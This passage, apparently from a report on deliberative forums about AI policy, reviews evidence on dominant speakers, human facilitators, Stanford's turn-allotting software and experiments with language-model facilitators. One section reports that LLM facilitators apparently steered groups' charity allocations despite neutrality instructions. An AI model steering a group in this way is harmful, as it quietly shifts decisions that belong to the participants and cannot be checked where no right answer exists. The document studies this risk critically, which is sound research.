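People who start with no opinion are also largely missing from measures of opinion change. In Shaping Our Future, "no opinion" made up 14.0% of answers before the event and 3.2% after it. Kim treated these answers as missing because a shift can't be measured without a starting position. Yet someone with no opinion is probably easier to influence than someone with a firm one. If a confident engineer gives three undecided people their first opinion on AI companions, their answers will count in the final result but not as individual shifts.

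### Why some groups move further than others

If a typical group's average moved by about 0.09, conversation may or may not have caused some of that movement. The groups in *Deliberative Distortions* had about 15 members each. If each member had changed their answers independently, by the typical individual amount and in a random direction, the group's average would have moved by roughly 0.05 by chance. Briefing papers and experts could account for much of the rest. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers need to compare groups that differ in who talked to whom.

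In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks held town halls in 19 American cities, where nearly 3,000 people discussed the federal budget deficit. These weren't Deliberative Polls, and the organisers recruited through local groups instead of drawing a random sample. But participants had balanced reading material, a trained moderator at each table and private questionnaires before and after. The organisers seated people at random, so some of the 339 tables had more conservatives and others more liberals.

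Participants who sat with more conservatives became more conservative, and those who sat with more liberals became more liberal. People at the same table also tended to shift in the same direction on particular proposals, beyond what their general politics could explain. The researchers found the same patterns at a similar event on health care in California in 2007. Because seating was random, this is strong evidence that conversation changes opinions and can move different groups in different directions.

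The researchers doubted that conformity was responsible, since people gave their final answers in private. Privacy removes the reason to pretend, but a person who defers to a confident neighbour during the discussion may sincerely agree with him by the time he gives his final answers. Participants who found the discussion informative were more likely to move against their usual politics. This fits learning better than deference, though people may also call a discussion informative because it changed their minds.

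The town halls can't show whether a few people at each table did most of the persuading. The researchers averaged the starting opinions of a person's tablemates, so one overbearing conservative and several mild ones could produce the same average. Each table also had its own moderator, whose habits might have shifted everyone's opinions in the same direction.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 6,232 statements made by participants in Shaping Our Future as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). They then compared each group's average rating with the change in its members' opinions, adjusting for the group's starting opinion, the proposal and the length of the discussion. A group whose statements averaged half a point more supportive ended up 0.8 points more favourable on the 0–10 questionnaire.

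Opinions also followed the discussion among members who said nothing about the proposal, who made up 28% of a group on average. For them, the same half-point difference went with a shift of about 0.6 points. This suggests that the pattern isn't only due to people speaking up after they had already changed their minds. The silent members were probably influenced by what they heard. They are unlikely to have simply reacted to the briefing in the same way as the speakers, because the organisers had assigned people to groups more or less at random.

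The link was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes to support their points. The novelty of the statements made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that reasons matter, if personal stories count as reasons. It doesn't rule out dominance, because every statement counted equally in the group's average. One participant took 36 turns on the first day, when the average was 8. If she spent most of them arguing for one proposal, she could have made her group's discussion much more favourable to it, and the others might have followed.

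### Reshuffled opinions on chatbots

Goyal and colleagues also analysed Meta's forums on virtual reality and on chatbots, which had a control group but no clean way to match transcripts to questions. They asked whether participants stayed in the same order when ranked by enthusiasm. That order stays the same if everyone moves a little toward the average, but if people reconsider, some sceptics should end up more enthusiastic than some initial enthusiasts.

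Their measure, Kendall's τ, is roughly the share of participant pairs that kept the same order minus the share that switched. A value of 1 means that no pair switched. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, the median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. Participants' opinions were more reshuffled than the controls' on 41 of the 44 questions. The control group's low figure also shows how much people's answers to such questions change when they only take the survey twice.

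Goyal and colleagues see the extra reshuffling as a sign of real reconsideration rather than conformity. That would be right within a single group, but they calculated τ across all participants, who had talked in many groups. If a forceful enthusiast wins over one group and a forceful sceptic wins over another, people in the first will overtake people in the second, and τ will fall. Dominance within groups could therefore produce the same pattern as reconsideration. Calculating τ within each group would help, although groups of around ten people would give noisy results.

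### Would the result hold for an assembly that writes a joint text?

Luskin and colleagues say that other deliberative formats sometimes do produce strong movement toward the advantaged, and they credit three features of the Deliberative Poll with preventing it.

The most important feature of a Deliberative Poll is probably that participants don't have to agree. Nobody asks the group for a decision, so a member who is alone in her opinion can keep it without holding anyone up. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, has to produce recommendations by a deadline, so members who want to finish have a reason to go along with whichever view seems to be winning, and perhaps with whoever sounds most certain.

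Deliberative Polls also avoid open votes. Participants can say what they think a policy would do and whether that would be good or bad, but organisers discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer. Some polls have measured opinion halfway through, but only with confidential questionnaires. An assembly can use a secret ballot, as the one in Snohomish County did, but it can't easily discourage members from stating their preferences, because people drafting a rule together have to tell each other what they want in it.

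The remaining feature is random selection followed by random assignment to groups, which makes each group a small cross-section of the population. Each group then has a wider range of opinions, so someone is more likely to object to a one-sided argument. An assembly can also assign members to working groups at random, but it may be tempted to let them choose their topics. The people most enthusiastic about AI companions might then write the first draft of the rule on them.

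These explanations are plausible, and the experiment with groups of five showed that changing the decision rule can change who talks. But the 21 polls can't show how much each feature matters, because they all used the same basic format. Luskin and colleagues concede that there is little systematic evidence on individual features. If an assembly used random groups and secret ballots but also asked for a joint text, it might keep most of the protection, or the joint text might remove most of it.

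In the earlier example, a single assembly that discusses everything together would also have the full error of 0.10, compared with about 0.014 for a forum of 50 groups.

A voting threshold can magnify a small bias. At Snohomish's threshold of 24 votes out of 29, a rule passes about 46% of the time if each member independently has an 80% chance of supporting it, and about 63% of the time if a shared bias raises that chance to 83%. In a Deliberative Poll, the same bias would raise expected support from 80% to 83%, and the company's staff would probably interpret both figures the same way.

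Organisers could test the effect of requiring a joint decision by randomly asking half the groups at an event to agree on the wording of a rule and the other half only to discuss it. All the groups would have the same briefing and panel of experts, and everyone would then answer the same private questionnaire. If the groups that had to agree moved further toward the views of their most talkative or best-educated members, the pressure to decide would be the likely cause. Organisers could also use the private answers to check whether the agreed wording matched what each group's members thought.

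## Human facilitators and software that allots speaking turns

The fourth premise is that facilitation does not remove the shift that dominant speakers cause. Facilitators have several standard techniques against dominance, each of which acts mainly on how long people talk, how seriously others take them, or what the group discusses. Researchers have tested few of these techniques separately. There is better evidence that facilitators can change what a group concludes, and Stanford designed the software for its forums on AI partly to avoid this.

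### Rounds, invitations and writing first

In a round, every member speaks briefly before anyone speaks twice. This makes shares of speaking time more equal. It also has a smaller effect on the agenda, because the group hears everyone's concerns before it concentrates on one.

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested a rule of this kind on 107 Yale students. In 24 small groups, the students discussed how their politics course should assess them, and then voted by secret ballot. The result was binding on the whole class, and none of the students knew it was an experiment. Some groups, chosen at random, talked freely. In the others, nobody could speak again until everyone had had a chance to speak, and first turns were limited to two minutes and later turns to one.

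A rule about speaking turns can change the result of a vote, at least sometimes. In the first vote, students chose between three short papers, which most preferred, and one short paper plus a long one. The rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points. In a second discussion, about exams, the increase was about eight points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

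The evidence is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. Spada and Vreeland treated the votes as independent, although students in the same group had heard the same discussion. If votes within a group were correlated at 0.3, the margins of error should be about 40% wider. The 17-point effect would then be significant only after adjusting for what students wanted beforehand.

Inviting quiet members to speak also affects floor share. It may raise their status a little too, because the facilitator signals that they have something worth hearing. Results from events with human moderators are mixed. Siu's five polls showed no significant gap in speaking time between men and women, but Marlène Gerber (2015) found that women, working-class participants and people from newer member states spoke significantly less at Europolis. In an experiment by Farrar and colleagues (2009), groups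 with active moderators did not reach consistently different views from groups with passive ones. That could mean that active moderation does little, or that it corrects different errors in different groups and the effects cancel out in the average.

Facilitators can also ask people to write down their ideas before anyone speaks. In the nominal group technique, which management researchers developed around 1970, members write in silence, read out one idea each in turn, discuss the list, and then rank the options privately. This mostly affects which ideas get discussed, because an idea gets onto the list even if its author struggles to break into a conversation. Collecting unsigned notes also hides the author's status.

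Research on brainstorming gives this some support. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found that people produce more ideas when they work alone than when they talk in a group, mainly because only one person in a group can speak at a time. But listing an idea doesn't make others take it seriously. The Phoenix jurors wrote down their preferences first, and dissenters of colour still had less effect on the verdict.

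### Separate meetings

Organisers sometimes let people with less power meet on their own before they join the full group. At an assembly on AI, for example, translators and call-centre workers might first meet without anyone from the technology industry. This reduces the influence of status, because the people they might defer to are absent. It also helps them shape the agenda, because they can bring their own list of demands to the joint session.

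The main objection is that people who already agree will hear arguments from only one side and become more extreme. The Finnish researchers Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) tested this by having people discuss immigration in facilitated groups, some like-minded and some mixed. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to each other. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) then compared like-minded groups that had a facilitator and discussion rules with like-minded groups that talked freely. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the facilitated ones.

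This is some of the best evidence that facilitation changes a group's final views. However, it concerns extremity, and a group can avoid becoming extreme while still following its most confident member. People who share an opinion about immigration still differ in education and income. Himmelroos, Lauri Rapeli and Grönlund (2017) found that participants with greater resources tended to be more active in discussions among like-minded people in Finland.

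Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond (2009) argued for separate meetings of disempowered people in particular. They said that such groups need not become narrow or conformist, and that their conclusions should feed into a wider discussion. None of these studies tested whether people who had met separately then had more influence in a mixed group, which is what an organiser worried about dominance would most want to know.

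### Facilitators who change the result

A facilitator steers a group when they change what it decides, whether or not they mean to. The largest estimate of steering comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, where the UN Development Programme organised a national deliberation on economic priorities. The organisers chose discussion leaders from public officials and civil society leaders and assigned them to groups at random, some to more than one group. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used the random assignment to estimate how much the leaders influenced their groups. If the leaders had no effect, two groups with the same leader should have been no more alike than any other two.

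On many questions, who led the group accounted for over a third of the variation in the outcome. Suppose that support for some priority typically varied by 15 percentage points around the national average. With a third of the variance due to leaders, their effect alone would typically be

15 × √(1/3) ≈ 8.7 percentage points

When each leader runs only a few groups, leaders will seem to explain some of the variation between groups just by chance. But opinions also moved toward the leaders' own preferences, which chance would not explain. Humphreys and colleagues recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups might have influenced the leaders instead. The researchers thought this unlikely because the leaders would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced. The leaders were also prominent people, so the estimate combines the influence of facilitating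 with the influence of social status.

The Yale experiment isolated the effect of the facilitator's opinion more cleanly. Spada and Vreeland used 12 graduate students as moderators and randomly assigned each discussion a script. Neutral moderators expressed no view, while the others made three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could nod or shake their heads as students spoke. The table shows the first discussion, with vote counts calculated from the published percentages.

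| Moderator's script | Students | Favoured the long paper beforehand | Voted for the long paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Argued for one short and one long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 |

Support for the long paper was about 20 percentage points higher with a moderator who argued for it than with a neutral one. In the discussion about exams, a moderator who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one from 94% to 74%. The caution about votes within a group applies here too, but both effects remain significant with the wider margins of error and after adjusting for starting preferences.

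Every biased script contained both arguments and an endorsement, so the experiment can't show whether students deferred to the moderators or were persuaded by the arguments. In one script, the moderator pointed out that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one, a good reason to choose that option. The professor had already told the class this, but some students may have forgotten. But the moderators complained that the script left them almost powerless, and a facilitator who could improvise might have had a larger effect. Spada had seen much rougher methods at budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators shouted and warned that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

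Facilitators don't always have a measurable effect. Sandefur, Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss what their country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation changed opinions beyond what information alone did, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or other group members had biased the results. The event resembled a Deliberative Poll, in which moderators are told to stay neutral. The contrast with São Tomé suggests that the choice of facilitators and the instructions they receive matter, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

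As with dominant speakers, averaging over many groups reduces the effect of facilitators' individual opinions but not of a bias they share. Spada and Vreeland suggest that training in conflict resolution could make moderators prefer consensus, and that this could help explain why Deliberative Polls don't show the polarisation that psychologists find in unmoderated groups. The Finnish comparison of free and facilitated discussion fits that suggestion.

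Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that a moderator may sway them, asking moderators for their views beforehand, and assigning moderators at random. These steps would help less with a facilitator who has no opinion on the proposals but decides which subjects are in scope, as in the Snohomish dispute about data centres.

### How the Stanford platform runs a discussion

The software used in the AI companies' forums removes the human moderator. The Brown Institute's *Self-Moderating Online Focus Groups and Deliberation*, an early description of the project, lists the problems it was meant to address: a small group dominating the conversation, a single topic taking too much time, and a biased moderator. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, a group that includes the software's designers as well as Fishkin and Siu, describe how it works in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (2023).

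Up to 20 people join a video room with their microphones off. Anyone who wants to talk presses a button to join a queue. When they reach the front, the software turns on their microphone for a fixed time, normally 45 seconds. Others can press an interrupt button to break in for up to 15 seconds, which does not count against the speaker's time. Someone who has been silent for three minutes sees a prompt to join the queue. Organisers can change all of these limits.

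The group has some control over the agenda. The screen lists the topics, with the main arguments for and against each. A participant who thinks the group has finished with a topic can press "Move On", which starts a vote among the others. A majority can end the topic early; otherwise the software eventually moves everyone along. Near the end, each person has 90 seconds to write a question for the experts. The group ranks, discusses and edits these questions, then chooses two. Writing the questions before discussing them lets someone who has barely spoken put one on the list.

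Participants can also report abusive or off-topic speakers, and if enough others agree, the software can suspend the speaker's turn. One human supervisor can watch many rooms.

The queue and the time limit affect each participant's share of the speaking time, and the votes affect the agenda. Nothing in the design directly affects status. Even with the audio-only option, participants can hear each other's accents and mention their jobs.

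Software that never comments on the proposals can't steer a group the way the Yale moderators did. Its rules could still favour some people over others, and because every group has the same rules, averaging across groups would not remove that bias.

### What parity with human moderators means

Gelauff and colleagues tested the platform in a 2020 Deliberative Poll on solar power, with 156 Tokyo residents in 15 groups. They compared it with two in-person Japanese polls that used human moderators, one on energy and environmental policy in Tokyo in 2012 and one on snow removal in Sapporo in 2014.

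Most of the comparison concerns how participants rated the event. They scored statements from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtracted the percentage who gave low scores (0–4) from the percentage who gave high ones (6–10). These are the results for six of the seven questions.

| Statement | In person, 2012 | In person, 2014 | Online, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups helped clarify my position | 84.1 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
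| Everyone had the opportunity to participate | 77.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| Members participated relatively equally | 44.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| There was an effort to consider opposing arguments | −14.7 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| The group covered the important aspects | 52.9 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| I learned a lot about people very different from me | 63.7 | 71.5 | 67.4 |

Over all seven questions, the in-person polls totaled 310 and 317, and the online poll totaled 339. Without the question about opposing arguments, the 2012 poll would lead the online poll by 325 to 301. According to the participants, the human moderators of 2012 did about as well as the software at keeping participation equal.

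The speaking-time records are more favourable to the software. In the Tokyo online poll, women spoke for an average of 168 seconds per session and men for 165, whereas women spoke considerably less than men in the 2012 poll. Speaking time online had no significant correlation with income or education, although older people spoke more (a correlation of 0.28). In a similar online poll in Hong Kong, speaking time was less equal between the sexes than in Tokyo, but more equal than in the 2012 poll.

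Parity therefore means that participants were about as satisfied and that men and women spoke for similar lengths of time. The study did not compare how opinions changed or test whether groups moved toward the views of their talkative or advantaged members. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. Pierce, Neeley and Budziak (2008) found that a neutral moderator makes people see a discussion as fairer, but participants may be satisfied with a discussion that seems fair even if everyone ended up agreeing with the engineer.

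The researchers didn't assign participants to formats at random. The 2012 poll took place the year after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when energy policy was unusually contentious, so it isn't surprising that its participants were less satisfied with how it treated opposing arguments.

*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, a Finnish study by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, has a much better design. It randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on a platform with automated moderation. All discussed drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten, with the same briefing and access to experts. The researchers predicted that changes in opinion and knowledge would not differ between the three formats, but their conference abstract gives no results.

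If that prediction is right, organisers could replace human moderators without changing the average result. That would not show that either kind of moderation prevents dominance, because all three formats had a moderator and both kinds might leave the same bias in place. With about 224 people in each format, a pull of 0.03 on a 0–1 scale toward one kind of participant could also easily go unnoticed. If opinions changed as much as they did in the 21 Deliberative Polls, the margin of error on a difference between two formats would be about ±0.05, even before allowing for people in the same group influencing each other.

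### Why some people still speak more

In Tokyo, men and women spoke for nearly the same time on average, but individuals varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 123 seconds around a mean of 165. In Shaping Our Future, which used the same platform, men spoke for considerably longer than others.

The most likely explanation is that the queue controls who speaks next but not how often each person asks to speak. Suppose ten people have half an hour to talk, which is enough for 40 turns of 45 seconds. Six of them press the button once each, and the other four rejoin the queue as soon as each of their turns ends, so those four share the remaining 34 turns. Each of the four gets about 21% of the speaking time and each of the six gets 2.5%, although everyone has followed the rules. A time limit on each turn doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit the number of turns.

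Letting people who have spoken least go first wouldn't help in this example either. The six quiet people never wait long, because they hardly ever ask to speak. In Tokyo, the averages imply slightly under half an hour of speech in each one-hour session. Instructions and writing questions took up some of the remaining time, but there were probably also times when nobody was speaking and quiet members could have spoken but didn't.

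The prompt is meant to help with this, but its default setting is crude. If ten people took full turns in strict rotation, each would be silent for six minutes and 45 seconds between turns. A prompt that appears after three minutes of silence would therefore go to everyone, even in this perfectly equal discussion, and people soon learn to ignore a message like that. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that a human moderator can judge from the conversation and people's faces when to bring someone in, and that their software can't. A person who thinks she has nothing useful to say may ignore a highlighted button but respond to a moderator who asks about her experience.

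The interrupt button may help assertive people too, depending on who uses it. The platform logs interruptions, so Stanford can check this. Voting to move on stops one person from keeping the group on a favourite subject, but it also lets a majority cut short a subject that matters to only a few. If a blind member wants to spend longer on how a chatbot describes images, the others can vote to end the topic as soon as they lose interest.

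The gap also varies between events that used the same software, so the participants and the subject must matter too. Tokyo residents discussing solar power and American students discussing electoral reform differ in too many ways to tell which difference changed the gap.

### Would equal time give equal influence?

If software did give everyone exactly the same speaking time, some people would probably still have more influence than others. Imagine a group of four graduates and six others, in which a person's influence depends on how long she speaks and how much weight listeners give to each minute. If they give a graduate's minute twice the weight of anyone else's, and the graduates take a fraction s of the time, then

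graduates' share of influence = 2s / (2s + (1 − s)) = 2s / (1 + s)

When the graduates take 55% of the speaking time, they have 71% of the influence. Equal time for each participant would reduce the graduates' share of the time to 40%, but they would still have 57% of the influence. To reduce their influence to 40%, the facilitator would have to limit them to 25% of the time, which would give each graduate half as much time as each of the other participants. Few organisers would defend that to the graduates, and they couldn't calculate the right limit because nobody knows the true weights.

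One assumption of the model is that people who talk more have more influence. Siu's polls and Shaping Our Future showed no consistent link between the two, and if there is none, equalising speaking time would achieve even less. The experiments in which the same words had a different effect coming from a man than from a woman are more relevant here, because a speaking queue can't change how people listen.

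Strict limits also cause problems when one participant knows more than the rest. Forty-five seconds may be enough to say that chatbots should not give medical advice, but not to explain how patients misread the labels on their medicines. The expert panel partly makes up for this, but each group can send it only two questions per session. If a participant who works in the industry tells her group that a safeguard is technically impossible, the others will usually have to decide for themselves whether to believe her.

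## Language models as facilitators

Stanford's software can offer everyone a turn, but it can't detect that a quiet member's point has gone unanswered or ask her what she has seen in her own job. A large language model (LLM) might do both, because it can respond to what people say. An LLM facilitator runs a live discussion by writing or speaking messages in it, unlike a system that collects individual views and drafts a group's statement. An LLM facilitator would also be cheap, whereas professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Few forums with 50 small groups could afford a professional for each.

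If such a model could remove the shift that dominant speakers cause, the fourth premise would be false. The experiments so far show that it can get quiet people to share information. They provide much less evidence that it makes participants' influence more equal, and some evidence that it changes what groups decide.

### How an LLM facilitator works

The model runs only at certain moments, when the meeting software sends it a transcript and a set of instructions, called a prompt. It then returns either a message or nothing. A designer has to decide what the model reads, when it intervenes, whom it addresses and what instructions it gets.

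Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, used a simple facilitator. Their software sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the full timestamped transcript, the names of those present and the minutes remaining. The model had no access to information that participants hadn't shared. It wrote to the group every 90 seconds, unless its own message was still the latest, and replied whenever someone tagged it.

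Other designs let the model decide when to intervene. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had the model fill in a short form stating its reasons and whether to respond, and told it to stay silent if unsure. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had GPT-5 score three possible interventions from 0 to 100 after each new message: a summary, a nudge to someone quiet, and a devil's advocate message for a group that was agreeing too fast. If the highest score was above 70, they sent GPT-5 a second request to write the message. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again with the longer transcript.

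A facilitator can write to the whole group, address one member by name in front of the others, or message that member privately. Naming people can get them talking, but some dislike it. One participant in a study by Alsobay and colleagues felt "a bit pressured".

Prompts for facilitator models differ in their priorities. Alsobay and colleagues told GPT-4o to make sure that everyone spoke and shared what they knew, and then to keep track of pros and cons. Parisi and colleagues' simplest prompt asked the model to help a group explore its views and move toward consensus on exact figures, and did not mention quiet members.

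### Thirty facts about three cities

Alsobay and colleagues used a hidden profile task, in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. Groups often fail the task because members spend their time on facts they all already have and tend to mention facts that support their own first choice.

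The researchers recruited 1,475 Americans and formed 281 groups, each with five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose which of three invented cities should host a large sporting event. Members knew each other only by colours such as Blue and Pink. If each favourable fact counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, the 30 facts about the cities gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers showed each member only about half of the facts, chosen so that Myloria led on every member's list, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2.

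Each group was randomly assigned to one of four conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had GPT-4o as facilitator, and some had a sixth participant in that role. The human facilitator was an ordinary recruit with the same core instructions as GPT-4o, so the experiment does not compare the model with a professional facilitator.

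| | No facilitator | One message | Human recruit | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts shared, compared with no facilitator | – | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The increase of 2.9 facts with GPT-4o is well beyond what chance would produce. Participants sent about as many messages as before, so their discussions contained more information without being longer. The least productive member of each group contributed 0.41 more new facts on average (95% interval 0.145 to 0.684), while the most productive member contributed no more than usual. Most of the gain probably came from people who would otherwise have added nothing, since there was no difference between conditions among groups in which everyone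 contributed.

GPT-4o may have achieved this by calling on people. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. It was also rated as more distracting, perhaps because its messages averaged 79 words and the humans' averaged 9.

None of this improved the decisions. Groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron slightly less often than groups without a facilitator, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from −23 to +6 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

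The last two rows of the table matter most for dominance. In 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, the facts that members had typed into the chat favoured Eldoron, but only 23% chose it. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups' choices followed the facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, more closely than the facts about Eldoron. Quiet members had put their information in front of the others, who apparently gave it too little weight. (The simple count of facts is the researchers' standard, and a participant could reasonably think that one fact about transport outweighs two about the weather.)

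### A facilitator that did improve decisions

Córdova and colleagues obtained the opposite result for decisions. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups agreed on the right candidate (32.6%). When GPT-5 messaged each member privately, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the figure was the same when it messaged the whole group.

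One likely reason is that the researchers had told these participants that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so each new fact brought a group closer to the answer. Alsobay and colleagues' participants had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered. Questions about how a chatbot should behave are more like the choice of city, since nobody can give an assembly a rule for weighing privacy against convenience. The devil's advocate messages and the newer model may also have helped.

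The measure could explain some of the gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitation roughly quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. If half of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, then about 80% of the facilitated groups would have been, and the share of unanimous groups that were right would have risen only from 65% to 70%. Most of the improvement would have come from groups agreeing more often. That is useful when there is a right answer, but in an assembly on AI values, a facilitator that makes unanimity more likely might simply add to the pressure to conform.

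Facilitation did not make participation more equal. The number of words each member wrote was about as unequal with GPT-5 as without it.

### Five-minute discussions about charity

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task with no right answer. In groups of three, each participant privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it with the group for five minutes by text chat under an animal pseudonym, and then divided it again. Every group did this three times with different charities. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the final allocations, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

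The first experiment (204 people in 68 groups) compared three models as facilitators. The second (675 people in 225 groups) is more informative because it included discussions without a facilitator for comparison. Each group had one of these, one with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that summarised the conversation, and one with a version that looked for six specific problems, including uneven participation.

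| | No facilitator | Summarising | Looking for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns by participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in turns between members (standard error) | 2.22 (0.19) | 2.39 (0.25) | 2.14 (0.23) |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Rise in agreement, 0–100 scale (standard error) | 28.9 (2.2) | 31.8 (2.0) | 26.4 (2.0) |

Neither version significantly affected agreement. Groups already agreed so often by the end of a discussion that there was little room for improvement.

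Participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The variance in turns would be zero if all three members took the same number, and between 2 and 3 if they took 4, 4 and 7, so inequality was only moderate to begin with. The estimates are also imprecise. If the conditions are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the problem-spotting version runs from a 30% fall in the variance to a 23% rise. A worthwhile improvement could have gone undetected, though there is no evidence of one in the data.

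Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many gave inclusion as a reason. One wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", a phrase that fits the written comments better than the ratings. Participants rated how heard they had felt right after each discussion, and these ratings were no higher with a facilitator. They wrote the comments to explain a preference they had just stated, and some may have looked for a respectable reason. Organisers who judge a facilitator by participants' comments could easily conclude that it had equalised a discussion when it hadn't.

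### Why the two experiments differ on participation

GPT-4o raised the minimum contribution in one experiment, and Gemini left the balance of turns unchanged in the other. Differences between the models could partly explain the different results, but four features of the experiments seem more important.

The prompts gave the models different priorities. GPT-4o's first task was to draw everyone out. The summarising version of Gemini had no such instruction, and for the problem-spotting version this was one of six instructions. The problem-spotting version detected uneven participation 277 times and usually chose to invite quiet members to speak, but it detected hasty or unexplained agreement more than twice as often.

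In the city task, a silent member also held facts that nobody else had, so a facilitator who asked Pink what she knew was almost certain to get something new. In a charity group, all three members had the same information, so someone who had already said "I'm happy with 40/30/30" might have had nothing to add.

Group size probably mattered too. It is easier to go unnoticed among five people than among three, so a facilitator had more opportunity to draw out quiet participants in the larger groups.

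The two teams also measured different things. Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts, while Parisi and colleagues counted turns. A person who types one useful line raises the count of new facts, even if she writes 3% of the words and a colleague writes 50%. The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Participants held private information and received nudges, as in the city task, and groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7), but the inequality in words stayed the same. Those groups had only three members, so group size could still be part of the explanation.

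If much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, the results are compatible. A language model can bring a missing fact or objection into a discussion without changing who talks most. That would still be useful to an assembly drafting rules on AI. For example, a blind member's single remark about image descriptions could prevent a bad rule, provided the others act on it.

### Money that moved between charities

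Parisi and colleagues also found that participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Neither prompt favoured any charity, and both included an instruction to be neutral.

In the transcripts, the facilitators often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, which could explain the shifts. If one member suggests giving a charity nothing and the facilitator includes "50/50/0" in a summary, an eccentric proposal starts to look like one of the main options. The shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups had disagreed more, which fits this explanation.

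This would be unintended steering. The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) implies. Parisi and colleagues had not planned the experiment to detect steering and describe the analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 comparisons, and the largest of 18 estimates is likely to be an overestimate. The two results for the Global Fund for Women also share a baseline, so if the groups without a facilitator happened to give it an unusually large share, both facilitators would appear to have reduced that share. And since the comparison used final allocations, part of the gap could have existed before the discussion began.

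The calculation may also have treated people who had just agreed with each other as independent. If each group of three effectively provided one opinion, a p-value just below 0.001 would rise to about 0.06.

Organisers should still take the possibility seriously, because if the same model runs every group with the same prompt, the groups will share any leaning it has, and averaging won't remove it. A shift of 5.5 percentage points would be about four times the typical random error (0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1) in the earlier example of 50 groups.

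Steering can improve a group's decisions, as Córdova and colleagues' facilitator did. They could tell because the task had a right answer. The question of how strictly to limit AI companions has no such answer, so if a facilitator moves an assembly toward stricter limits, nobody can check whether it helped members think or merely repeated the strictest proposal most often.

### Speaking up against seniors

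In these experiments, participants were strangers with invented names, so they had few clues to each other's status. Someone who disagrees with a more powerful person may need more than an invitation to speak. Many tools show a group how unevenly its members share speaking time, but *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) points out that people still have to voice a risky point in public themselves.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for a model to help. The study put 96 Koreans in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and assigned the roles at random. The chat labelled every message with its author's role, and the seniors would later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Different briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, such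 as promoting a less proven candidate to team leader.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with GPT-4o. In half of the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also write privately to the model, which reworded her points and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell which of the model's objections had come from her.

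The relay made juniors feel worse, although it seemed the better protection. On a seven-point scale, they rated their psychological safety (roughly, how safe they felt disagreeing) at 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with the model's own counterarguments and 3.17 with the relay. Their satisfaction with the outcome rose by about 1.2 points with counterarguments and fell by about 0.6 with the relay. In interviews, some juniors said the group had passed over their points. A senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

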